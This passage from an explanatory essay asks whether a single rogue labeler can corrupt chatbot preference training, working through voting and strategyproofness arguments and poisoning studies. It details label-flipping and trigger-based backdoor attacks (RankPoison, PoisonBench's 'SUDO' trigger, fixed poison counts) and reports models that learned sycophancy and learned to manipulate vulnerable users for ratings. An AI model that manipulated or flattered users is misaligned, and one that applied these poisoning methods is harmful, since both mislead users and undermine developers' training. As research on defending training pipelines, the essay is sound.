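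Meta's design also includes a stage that the MIT experiments left out, a reward model between the ratings and the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor faded at this stage, and a claim about wags would face the same obstacle, because the reward model can reward the claim only if the chatbot happens to mention the jungle during training.

### Does a habit learned in one setting spread?

The attack works only if a change made under an unusual prompt spreads to ordinary conversations. OpenAI caused this kind of spread by accident. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under that personality's instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written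 without those instructions.

The habit remained concentrated where OpenAI had rewarded it. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. Yet GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, still mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the data it had used to train that model. Model-written answers can carry a habit into later training even after the original reward is gone. However, this reward came from OpenAI itself and probably influenced the model much more than a few hundred clicks from one user would.

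Other research suggests that the spread can be narrow. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that, in experiments with simulated users, models reliably learned to manipulate people for better ratings, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. In an earlier version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, the models aimed their manipulation precisely at the most vulnerable users. So feedback from a small group can teach a model something new, but the model may learn to do it only for people who resemble that group. Similarly, a model could learn to favor the false statement about wags when someone offers it the choice, and still answer everyone else as before. The low rates in written answers seem to fit this pattern well.

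### Would the developer notice?

User ratings have already damaged a commercial model once, and the tests before release didn't prevent it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

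OpenAI thinks using the clicks was one of several changes that together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The episode is weak evidence for the power of a single user, since the clicks reflected a taste that many people shared. It is better evidence about how easily problems are detected. Flattery affected conversations on every subject, so its effects were obvious within days, but a false claim about an obscure product could remain in a model for months before someone who knew it was false happened to ask about it.

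A live loop might make the attack easier to repeat. Hilel and colleagues trained each model once, so they didn't test a second round of ratings. If the first update made the model mention the jungle in even a few of its ordinary answers about wags, the user could drop the special prompt and upvote those answers directly. The rated question and the target question would then be the same, and a reward model would finally have jungle answers to reward.

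## The case that the combining rule decides how much one labeler can do

Both cases so far depend on how many labels the rogue has, either in total or on one topic. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who may lie to get their way, look instead at how the system combines the labels.

Suppose five labelers each state how long a chatbot's answers should be, and their true preferences are 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200 words. If they all answer honestly and the developer uses the average, answers will be 130 words long. But the labeler who wants 200 words can get that by asking for 550, and any labeler who wanted 1,000-word answers could get them by asking for a high enough number.

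If the developer uses the median, the middle request, answers will be 120 words long. The labeler who wants 200 words can't change that by asking for 550, because 200 is already above the median. Asking for 0 would move the median to 100, further from what the labeler wants. No single labeler can move the median below 100 or above 150, the requests on either side of it.

A rule is strategyproof if no labeler can get a result they like better by lying, whatever the others report. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains that a single voter can move an average anywhere, whereas Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median of reports along a single line is strategyproof. The midpoint of the two middle reports, a natural choice when the number of voters is even, is not strategyproof. If two people want 0 and 1, the first can get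 exactly 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's solution was essentially to add a fictitious voter, so that there is always a single middle report.

Labelers who compare answers can only click on A or B, not ask for 550 words, so how much they can exaggerate depends on what the system calculates from the clicks.

### One loud labeler against 99 mild ones

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategic labelers. Each answer is again a list of features, and a labeler's reward for it is the sum of those features, weighted by the labeler's own private weights. Labelers' clicks follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeler chooses false weights and clicks as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the model with the highest social welfare, which is the average of the labelers' true rewards.

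One method they attack, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's weights separately and then picks the policy with the highest total reward after allowing for estimation error. They prove that one strategic labeler can make the chosen policy almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof uses three features, but two are enough to show how it works.

Suppose the two features are clarity and semicolons. Answer A is clear and has no semicolons, so its features are (1, 0). Answer B is unclear and full of semicolons, so its features are (0, 1). The 99 honest labelers each give clarity a weight of 0.1. R, the rogue in the running example, finds clear answers slightly dull and gives clarity a weight of −0.01. Every labeler gives semicolons a weight of 0. If everyone reports honestly, A scores 99 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 9.89 in total and B scores 0, so the developer trains the model to give A.

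Now R clicks as if clarity had no weight and semicolons had a weight of 10. The totals become 9.9 for A and 10 for B, so everyone gets B. The honest labelers lose a total of 9.9, while R gains 0.01. R doesn't care about semicolons either, but lying about them works because no honest labeler has a preference about them that would offset the false one. Even if R's true dislike of clarity were a thousand times weaker, R would still gain by lying, and the damage would be the same.

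The attack works only if R can claim a weight as large as those of the other 99 labelers combined. If the developer capped every weight at 1, B would score 1 and lose badly. (Training methods can also limit one person's influence through the loss function or through privacy-style noise.)

Methods designed to protect minorities can have a similar weakness. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for whichever labeler is worst off, so a labeler can gain by appearing worse off than they are. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeler gets a reward of 0.5 from answer A and 0.75 from answer B, and another gets 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks A because A's lowest reward is higher than B's. If the first labeler pretends to get nothing from A, the method switches to B.

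### Pooling the clicks gives a different winner

R's clicks are less extreme than its weight of 10 suggests. When shown A and B, an honest labeler picks A 52.5% of the time, because sigmoid(0.1) is 0.525, while R picks B practically every time. A method that fits each labeler separately turns R's consistency into a weight 100 times as large as anyone else's.

InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant instead used reward models trained on everyone's comparisons together. If all 100 labelers judge the pair equally often, A gets 99% of 52.5%, or about 52% of the votes, and wins. R would need nearly 5% of the labels to reverse that. The same clicks from the same people can produce opposite results under two combining rules, which strongly supports the mechanism-design view. But it also means that the "almost arbitrarily bad" result doesn't apply to systems that simply pool the clicks.

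Pooling still leaves labelers some reasons to lie. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. Voters have long known that they can manipulate this rule by ranking their favorite's main rival below candidates they like less.

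Suppose five labelers each compare every pair among four answers. Three rank them B, A, C, D, and two rank them A, B, C, D. B wins 13 comparisons and A wins 12, so B comes first. If one of A's supporters falsely votes for C over B and for D over B, B drops to 11 wins and A comes first, even though three of the five labelers still prefer B to A.

This kind of lie can decide only close contests. With 100 labelers who split 60 to 40 in the same way, B would lead by 260 wins to 240. Each liar takes two wins from B, so 11 of A's 40 supporters would have to lie to put A ahead.

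A labeler also has to know that the system combines votes this way and which answers are close rivals. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand the combining rule. Most paid labelers see neither the other votes nor the scores, so they would have to guess.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring description of pooled training. It shows that, on average, pooled training serves people exactly as well as a system that picks a random labeler for each question and follows that person's choice. Under that system, if R supplied 1% of the labels on every question, R would decide 1% of the choices.

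Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if labelers' honest clicks always go to the answer they prefer, none of them can gain by lying, because a false click gives that person's share of the vote to the answer they like less. But real people waver, and a labeler who would honestly pick A 60% of the time can pick it every time instead. The paper shows that this exaggeration always helps the labeler, at least slightly. For R, it raises A's share of the pooled vote by 0.4 percentage points.

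Even that could matter in a near tie if the drift penalty is weak. Moving the pooled vote from 50% to 50.4% widens the reward gap between the two answers by 0.016. With β at 0.01, the ideal solution changes the odds between them fivefold. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave this step out, because their finished model chooses between answers with the same probabilities it learned from the labels.

Their finished model also chooses between only two answers at a time. The Borda trick needs a third answer to rank above the rival, and a chatbot can choose among countless answers.

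### The price of making every lie pointless

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, explains why the number of options matters. If a voting rule leaves nothing to chance, allows any of at least three candidates to win, and doesn't simply obey one voter, then there is at least one situation in which a voter does better by lying.

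Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to preference training by treating the possible answers to a prompt as candidates. They give each answer its own feature, so a labeler can value every answer independently. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either follow a single labeler's preferences or choose from at most two answers.

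Both options can turn out very badly. Suppose the method always picks R's favorite, and R likes A slightly more than B, while the other 99 labelers like B best and A least. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 100. If the method can choose between only two answers, everyone's two favorites may be among the answers it excludes, and the answer it picks may be worth almost nothing. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

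The problem remains when the rule uses chance. Drawing one labeler at random and giving them what they ask for is strategyproof, because a labeler who lies and is drawn can only hurt themselves. But suppose 100 labelers have 100 different favorites and all share a second choice. The draw always picks somebody's favorite, worth about 1 in total, even though the shared second choice is worth nearly 100. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that every strategyproof rule involving chance is a mixture of such draws and rules limited to two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to extend their bound to random policies.

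This loss comes from removing every reason to lie and arises even if all 100 labelers are honest, so it doesn't measure how much damage R could do under an ordinary rule. The loss also requires an unlucky pattern of tastes. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random-labeler rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare on these datasets, although some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

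A strategyproof rule also offers little protection against a saboteur who sincerely wants bad answers. Under the random draw, R can spoil 1% of the answers by honestly asking for bad ones.

### Taking the median of 100 separate fits

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's clicks. The method works as follows:

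1. Fit each labeler's weights separately.
2. Put a margin of error around each fit, which is wider where the labeler's comparisons reveal less.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
4. Score every candidate policy using the least favorable medians that the margins allow, and choose the policy with the best score.

In the semicolon example, if the fits are accurate, the median weight is 0.1 for clarity and 0 for semicolons. Answer A wins, and would still win if R's clicks matched a semicolon weight of a million.

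The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fits can create small opportunities to gain by lying. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a labeler's gain from lying is at most about

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ (kappa) is large if some policies depend on features that the labeler's comparisons barely test. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

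With honest labelers, the shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + c × k × √(d/n)

where c measures how badly the labelers' data covers the best policy. The first term reflects the difference between the median taste and the average one, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of labelers, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

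That is a serious obstacle in practice. In the running example each labeler supplies 200 comparisons, so with 15 features √(d/n) is 0.27, and the second term multiplies this by 100. Because constants are omitted, these numbers don't translate directly into lost welfare, but they suggest that 200 comparisons per person are too few for a useful guarantee. A language model with 7 billion parameters typically represents text internally with about 4,096 numbers, and 200 comparisons can't determine 4,096 separate weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit individual labelers' weights for chatbot answers, but they first compressed the answers to 15 features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough in practice.

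The comparisons also have to be varied, because someone who has judged only cooking answers reveals little about how they would judge medical advice. In the theory, labelers can't affect this variety, because it depends on which pairs they see, not how they vote. At Anthropic, though, workers wrote their own prompts, so a strategic worker could have influenced the variety as well.

If R were the only person who had judged answers about wags, the made-up animal, the other 99 margins of error would be very wide for any feature specific to wags. The least favorable median would then count against any answer that relied on such a feature, so the model should avoid the subject as far as it can. That would stop R, but it would also stop an honest expert who was the only person qualified to judge a topic.

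Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, and that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. Neither assumption fits a chatbot very well. Preference training usually changes the features themselves, and a more detailed answer also tends to be longer. The counterexamples are still valid, since a method that fails in a simple setting is not strategyproof in general. But the guarantee for the median holds only under these assumptions.

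The geometric median considers all features together. It is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports, as if each labeler pulled on it with the same force. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that no minority can drag it arbitrarily far, but that a labeler can still gain by lying. In one of their three-voter examples, a liar brings the result up to 13% closer to what they want. The researchers also prove that the relative gain can be arbitrarily large in other arrangements, but only if the liar's ideal point is in a very precise place.

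Even robust rules work less well when honest people disagree widely, because a rule that accepts very different honest opinions also has to accept labels from a rogue who imitates one. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on how well any learning method can resist poisoned data in that situation.

### Changing labelers' weights as the loop runs

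The median method works on a fixed dataset, so R has to choose a lie without seeing its effect. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies a live loop, where labelers have more opportunities to manipulate the system but the developer can learn whom to trust.

In each round, every labeler reports a probability that answer A is better than answer B, for a whole batch of pairs. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model with DPO. It then releases the model and learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair was really better. Finally, it updates each labeler's weight:

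new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A was better and 0 if B was. The step size α sets how quickly a labeler loses weight for being wrong.

Under squared error, a labeler who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report exactly what they believe. If they believe that A has a 70% chance of being better, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound more convincing raises it to 0.30.

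For 100 labelers and a year of weekly rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.28. Suppose the honest labelers correctly report a probability of 70% for every pair and R always reports 0%. R's expected error is 0.7, and after ten weeks R has about a fifth of an honest labeler's weight.

Hao and Duan prove that the system's total excess error, compared with always trusting the best single labeler, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks toward zero. With a plain average, the excess per round doesn't shrink toward zero, because the most accurate labeler never gets more influence than the others.

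The median also fails in this model, because labelers want influence and can get it by guessing what the middle report will be and copying it. This doesn't contradict Moulin's result, which assumes that voters want the outcome to be close to their own preference.

The scheme depends heavily on learning which answer was really better. Customers normally see only one answer, and their reactions are also feedback that a rogue could falsify. Hao and Duan's simulations don't test this, because they used real Reddit posts but generated the labelers' opinions and the correct answers at random.

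R may also want to change the answers on one topic, such as wool stains, and could report honestly about everything else. If wool stains are 1% of the items, R's average error rises only from 0.21 to about 0.215, and after a year R still has about 93% of an honest labeler's weight. The other 99 labelers would still outvote R on wool, but only because this scheme has every labeler judge every item.

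## Does the damage depend on the share of bad labels or on their number?

Suppose the developer in the running example collects ten times as much honest data, while R still supplies 200 labels. R's share of the total falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the damage depends on that share, it should shrink to roughly a tenth. If it depends on the number of bad labels, it should stay the same, and the developer will have paid for nearly 180,000 extra labels that give no protection against R.

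Most experiments on poisoned preference data can't show whether the damage depends on the share of bad labels or on their number. When a researcher corrupts 1% of a dataset and then 5% of it, both increase, so a stronger effect at 5% could come from either. Separating the two requires adding clean data while keeping the bad examples fixed.

### Experiments that raised both together

Two studies gave the attacker roughly the power of a paid labeler, who can reverse judgments but can't write prompts or answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs more where providers charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, takes the comparisons in which the shorter answer won, keeps those where a clean reward model scores the two answers similarly, and reverses the ones with the largest difference in length. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues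 (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for a smaller set of reversals that would have the same effect.

In other studies, the attacker could also change the text. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) added whole comparisons in which the winning answer praised or criticized a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. It then used best-of-N, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and the language model learns to imitate it. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma et al., 2024) tested 22 models with DPO. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some prompts, then either rewrote the preferred answer to mention a name such as Tesla or reversed the label to favor a less helpful answer.

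In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also combined triggers with reversed labels. They used the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, who had to poison about 5% of the data for their backdoor to survive reinforcement learning.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Goal | Training | Bad comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
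| Wang and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 5%, about 16,500 | Longer answers than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole comparisons | Praise or criticism of a chosen name | Reward model, then best-of-N | 1% (3,500) or 4.6% (2,000) | 18 of 24 attacks worked |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompt, plus answer or label | Mentions of a name, or worse answers | DPO | 3% for mentions, 5% for worse answers | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
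| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompt and label | Harmful answers after a trigger | DPO | 0.5%, about 212 | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 for randomly chosen comparisons |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers | DPO | 3.5% to 4.6% | Answers still grew longer, though often by less |

The results from 2023 and 2024 come from models such as LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5, which are several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would tolerate. The results are still useful for seeing what makes an attack stronger or weaker.

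*Best-of-Venom* used two datasets of different sizes. The larger one received more planted comparisons, 3,500 against 2,000, but they made up a smaller share of the data. In the larger dataset, the rate at which the reward model scored the planted answers above the honest winners rose from 65% to 90%. In the smaller one, it rose from 22% to 88%. The bigger shift came with the higher share, which suggests that share matters more than number. But this is weak evidence, because the datasets came from different sources and the clean reward models already favored the planted answers at very different rates.

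Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted answers where no labeler could, in the data for the first stage of training, when the language model learns by imitation. They expect that an attacker who could reach only the reward model would succeed mainly with names that the clean model already mentions in more than about 5% of its answers.

### Equal shares, unequal damage

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship, meaning that each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency of the planted name by the same factor. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, their fitted line is

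ln(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

This gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, and each percentage point of poison multiplies that frequency by about 4.2. The name appears in about 4.5% of answers at 3% poison and in nearly 80% at 5%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their results for this attack don't fit that conclusion. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, and the rapid growth comes at higher shares. These results also can't be used to tell whether the damage depends on the share of bad labels or on their number. Every point came from the same dataset, so the curve would have the same shape if it were plotted against the number of poisoned comparisons.

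Other choices, such as the trigger phrase, mattered at least as much as the amount of poisoned data. In tests on Llama 3 8B with the same number of poisoned examples and the same 3% share, the trigger "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 97 percentage points, "please" by 7, and "What do you think?" by 6.

The damage also depends heavily on which labels are reversed. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then picked the comparisons in which that model most strongly preferred the winning answer. Reversing 212 of these did about as much harm to Llama 2 7B, by GPT-4's ratings, as reversing roughly 1,700 chosen at random. The 212 did somewhat less harm when measured by a reward model's scores. The likely reason these reversals are so effective is that the pairs contrast a plainly harmful answer with a plainly harmless one, so each reversal teaches the model more.

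A labeler would struggle to find the best comparisons to reverse, because they differ from model to model. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. RankPoison also searches the whole dataset for suitable pairs, whereas a paid labeler sees only their own assignments. When Wang and colleagues picked at random from the comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 57% of prompts, compared with 73% under RankPoison.

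Kusaka and colleagues show that even a carefully chosen attack can include unnecessary label reversals. If the dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, different sets of reversed labels can lead to the same feature weights, so the attacker can look for a small one. Standard optimization software can solve this problem when the features are held fixed.

They applied this to RankPoison's 5% of reversed labels. The number of reversals fell by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It didn't fall on a dataset of 3,820, where the features outnumbered the training comparisons. So the share an attacker needs can go down as the dataset grows, which makes it risky to rely on a fixed percentage. But using fewer reversals also weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, it made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 27% longer on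 average instead of 55%, and it still took thousands of reversals, far more than a small constant number.

### Adding clean data around a fixed number of bad examples

The best evidence that the number matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which varied the amount of clean data and the number of bad examples separately.

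They first looked at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

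The second set of experiments is closer to a labeler's work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two finished chat models, meaning they trained them further on example answers. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German when the prompt contained a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share needed therefore fell about a hundredfold as the dataset grew. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, and it implies that a hundred times more data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 17%.

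The number of poisoned examples needed was "near-constant" across different amounts of clean data, but it changed considerably with other settings. When the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. A developer who shuffles old and new labels together before each round of training wouldn't get this benefit.

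Souly and colleagues did not test preference training. In both of their settings, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to imitate, whereas a labeler only ranks answers. With a reward model, the effect of that ranking also has to persist through reinforcement learning. Their result makes it much harder to assume that clean data dilutes poison, but it doesn't show that 250 bad votes can corrupt any chatbot.

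Hillel and colleagues ran a dilution test with preference training in their study of attacks through ordinary user ratings. They mixed 100 hostile ratings about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then preferred the false news on 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before training. In their main experiment, which mixed 200 hostile ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones, the figure was 80.7%. Halving the number of hostile ratings and cutting their share from 10% to 1% therefore lowered this figure by less than 8 percentage points.

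The damage may depend more on the number of bad labels than on their share. One suggested explanation is that hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push mostly at right angles to it, so adding more ordinary ratings doesn't cancel the hostile push.

That is plausible, but the test covers only multiple-choice questions, and the false facts rarely appeared in the model's written answers. The test doesn't show whether 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 would change what users read.

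### Counting only the labels on the same topic

The two views are easier to reconcile if the only honest labels that matter are those on the rogue labeler's topic. The following calculation extends the running example and does not appear in any of the studies above.

Suppose honest labelers supply 200 comparisons about wool stains, and 168 of them (84%) favor the better answer. If the developer assigns items at random, R gets 1% of the work on every topic, which is roughly two wool comparisons. Even if R picks the worse answer both times, the better answer still has 168 of 202 votes, or 83%.

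Suppose R can write the prompts, as Anthropic's workers did, and uses all 200 labels on wool. The better answer gets 168 of 400 votes, or 42%, and loses. R still supplies only 1% of all labels, but 50% of those on wool. A reward model that learned this split would score the worse answer higher by 0.32. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the ideal solution would multiply the odds in favor of the worse answer by about 25.

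What happens when the developer collects ten times as much honest data depends on the topics:

- If the new data has the same mix of topics as the old, there are now 2,000 honest votes about wool. The better answer has 1,680 of 2,200 votes, or 76%, and R loses.
- If all the new data is about programming, the vote on wool stays at 42%, even though R's global share has dropped to 0.1%.

In both experiments, R needs about 40% of the labels on a topic to win there, the same share that a rogue who votes on everything needs overall. R's 200 labels can therefore overturn up to about 294 honest ones on that topic. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would conclude that the share of bad labels matters, and one who ran only the second would conclude that their number does.

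The theory fits this picture better than it first appears to. Nika and colleagues proved that their attack on RLHF succeeds with a number of added comparisons roughly proportional to the number of clean ones. This result simplifies a formula that depends on how strongly the clean comparisons oppose the attacker's target, and it assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which every clean comparison adds to that opposition. If the clean data has no bearing on what the attacker wants to change, the number of added comparisons depends only on the penalty that keeps the reward model's weights small, however much clean data there is. If the honest labels already favor the attacker's target, the attacker doesn't need to add any comparisons.

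Random assignment protects the model for a related reason. Yang and colleagues show that in a simplified model trained with DPO, a reversed label changes the model only along the features in which the two answers differ. If none of the pairs that R receives differ in anything related to wool, R can reverse every one of them without changing how the model treats wool. An attack needs at least their minimum number of reversals, but that number isn't enough if the attacker has the wrong pairs.

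Local share also helps to explain why triggers are effective. When Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked without a trigger, reversing a chosen 25% of the labels had the same effect as reversing 50% at random, which leaves no information in the labels. That 25% is about 10,600 comparisons, roughly 50 times the 212 that gave the trigger attack a clear effect. Without a trigger, honest labels on the same kinds of harmful request counteract the reversed ones, but there are no honest labels on prompts containing the trigger phrase, so the attacker's local share there is 100%.

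The same idea applies to the dilution tests. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, none of the clean text showed the model behaving normally after the trigger, so adding more of it didn't lower the local share. Hillel and colleagues diluted their false financial news with general feedback that had little to do with the stock market.

Honest examples did weaken a backdoor when they dealt with the behavior it triggered. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to answer in German after a trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, although more than 9,800 ordinary examples in the original dataset hadn't prevented the backdoor. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the corrective examples came last. Still, none of them needed to contain the trigger, so a developer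 may be able to weaken a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

Unlike a secret phrase, a difference in length appears in almost every comparison. A rogue labeler who wants longer answers everywhere has to outweigh the honest labels across the whole dataset, so the local share of bad labels is the same as the global share. That may be why RankPoison needed about 16,500 reversed labels to lengthen the average answer from 63 tokens to 86, a fairly modest effect. If so, more honest data should weaken the attack, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

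### What local share doesn't explain

Local share doesn't fully determine the damage, because an attacker needs a certain number of examples even when a secret trigger ensures that no honest example opposes them. In the pretraining experiments, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, although the local share was 100% both times. Pathmanathan and colleagues found a similar threshold in Llama 2 7B when they chose which labels to reverse. Reversing 0.1% of the labels, about 43, had no more effect than random reversals, while reversing 0.5% had a clear effect.

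This threshold probably has more to do with how models learn than with bad labels outvoting good ones. Each training step changes the model only slightly, and the model has already learned the old behavior. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive steps, so putting several in one step partly wastes them. They leave this explanation for others to test. It would also fit their finding that a lower learning rate raises the number of poisoned examples needed.

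Local share also doesn't explain why Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed about ten times as much poison to reach the chat model as to corrupt the reward model. No honest labeler used the secret phrase in either case, so the local share was the same. The obstacle was reinforcement learning, and the number of labels on the topic is only part of what an attacker needs to overcome it.

The trigger results in *PoisonBench* only partly fit this pattern. Many honest prompts contain the word "please", and their labels reward answers that don't mention Tesla. That could explain why "please" was a poor trigger and "SUDO" a good one. But "think" is also a common word, and it raised mentions of Tesla by 57 points in Llama 3 8B.

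A deeper difficulty is deciding which labels count as being on the same topic. Honest votes about silk, for example, might help counter bad labels about wool stains. In *Best-of-Venom*, the planted comparisons covered all kinds of prompts and had only a name in common, so the relevant honest labels were presumably the few whose answers mentioned that name. The boundary depends on how the model generalizes, which nobody can determine in advance from a list of topics. Anyone who draws it after seeing the results can make local share fit almost any outcome.

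None of these studies ran a fair test, which would first define the set of comparisons used to calculate the share of bad labels. The test would keep 200 hostile comparisons about wool in every dataset, add honest comparisons about wool to one version and about programming to another, and then compare what the trained models write about wool.

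## Does a small live budget give one labeler more weight?

Human judgments are expensive, so developers try to train on fewer of them. This removes honest labels that would have counteracted R's. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a live loop with fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline training on 200,000. R's 200 labels would be 0.1% of the offline total but more than 1% of the live total.

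A loop like this might also strengthen R in two ways. People label the answers on which the reward model's predictions are least certain, and a false label may do more damage there. Each update also changes the answers that people judge next, so an early error can carry over into later rounds, although honest labels in those rounds can correct it.

### How the loop saves labels

The loop works through prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters writes sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. A labeler judges only one pair. The researchers attached 100 small neural networks to the reward model, and each network separately predicts which answer will win. The loop picks the pair on which those predictions vary most.

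The loop picks the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most, which aren't necessarily the pairs people find hardest. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of winning, their predictions match, and the loop skips the pair. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, a click will show which half is closer. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. At the start of training, the networks' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

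After each batch of 64 clicks, the loop updates the reward model and then immediately updates the language model. The clicks affect the language model only through the reward model. For each pair, the push toward an answer equals the reward model's predicted chance that the answer wins, minus one half, plus a small positive constant. Without that constant, the language model's performance eventually collapsed, as it had in earlier online methods.

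The loop then reuses the reward model's scores on pairs that nobody has judged. For each of the 64 prompts, the language model trains on the judged pair and on a pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers. It also trains on two pairs from each of 64 new prompts, which no labeler judges, for a total of 256 pairs from 64 clicks. A false click that shifts the scores can therefore change how the language model learns from answers that no labeler sees. Honest clicks spread in the same way, though, so the reuse alone doesn't favor R.

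Asghari and colleagues simulated all the clicks with a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. The simulated choices were noisy, but they all came from one consistent set of preferences. The experiment included neither a rogue labeler nor a crowd of people with different tastes, so we can't tell from it how much of the tenfold saving would remain with real labelers.

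### A larger share of a smaller total

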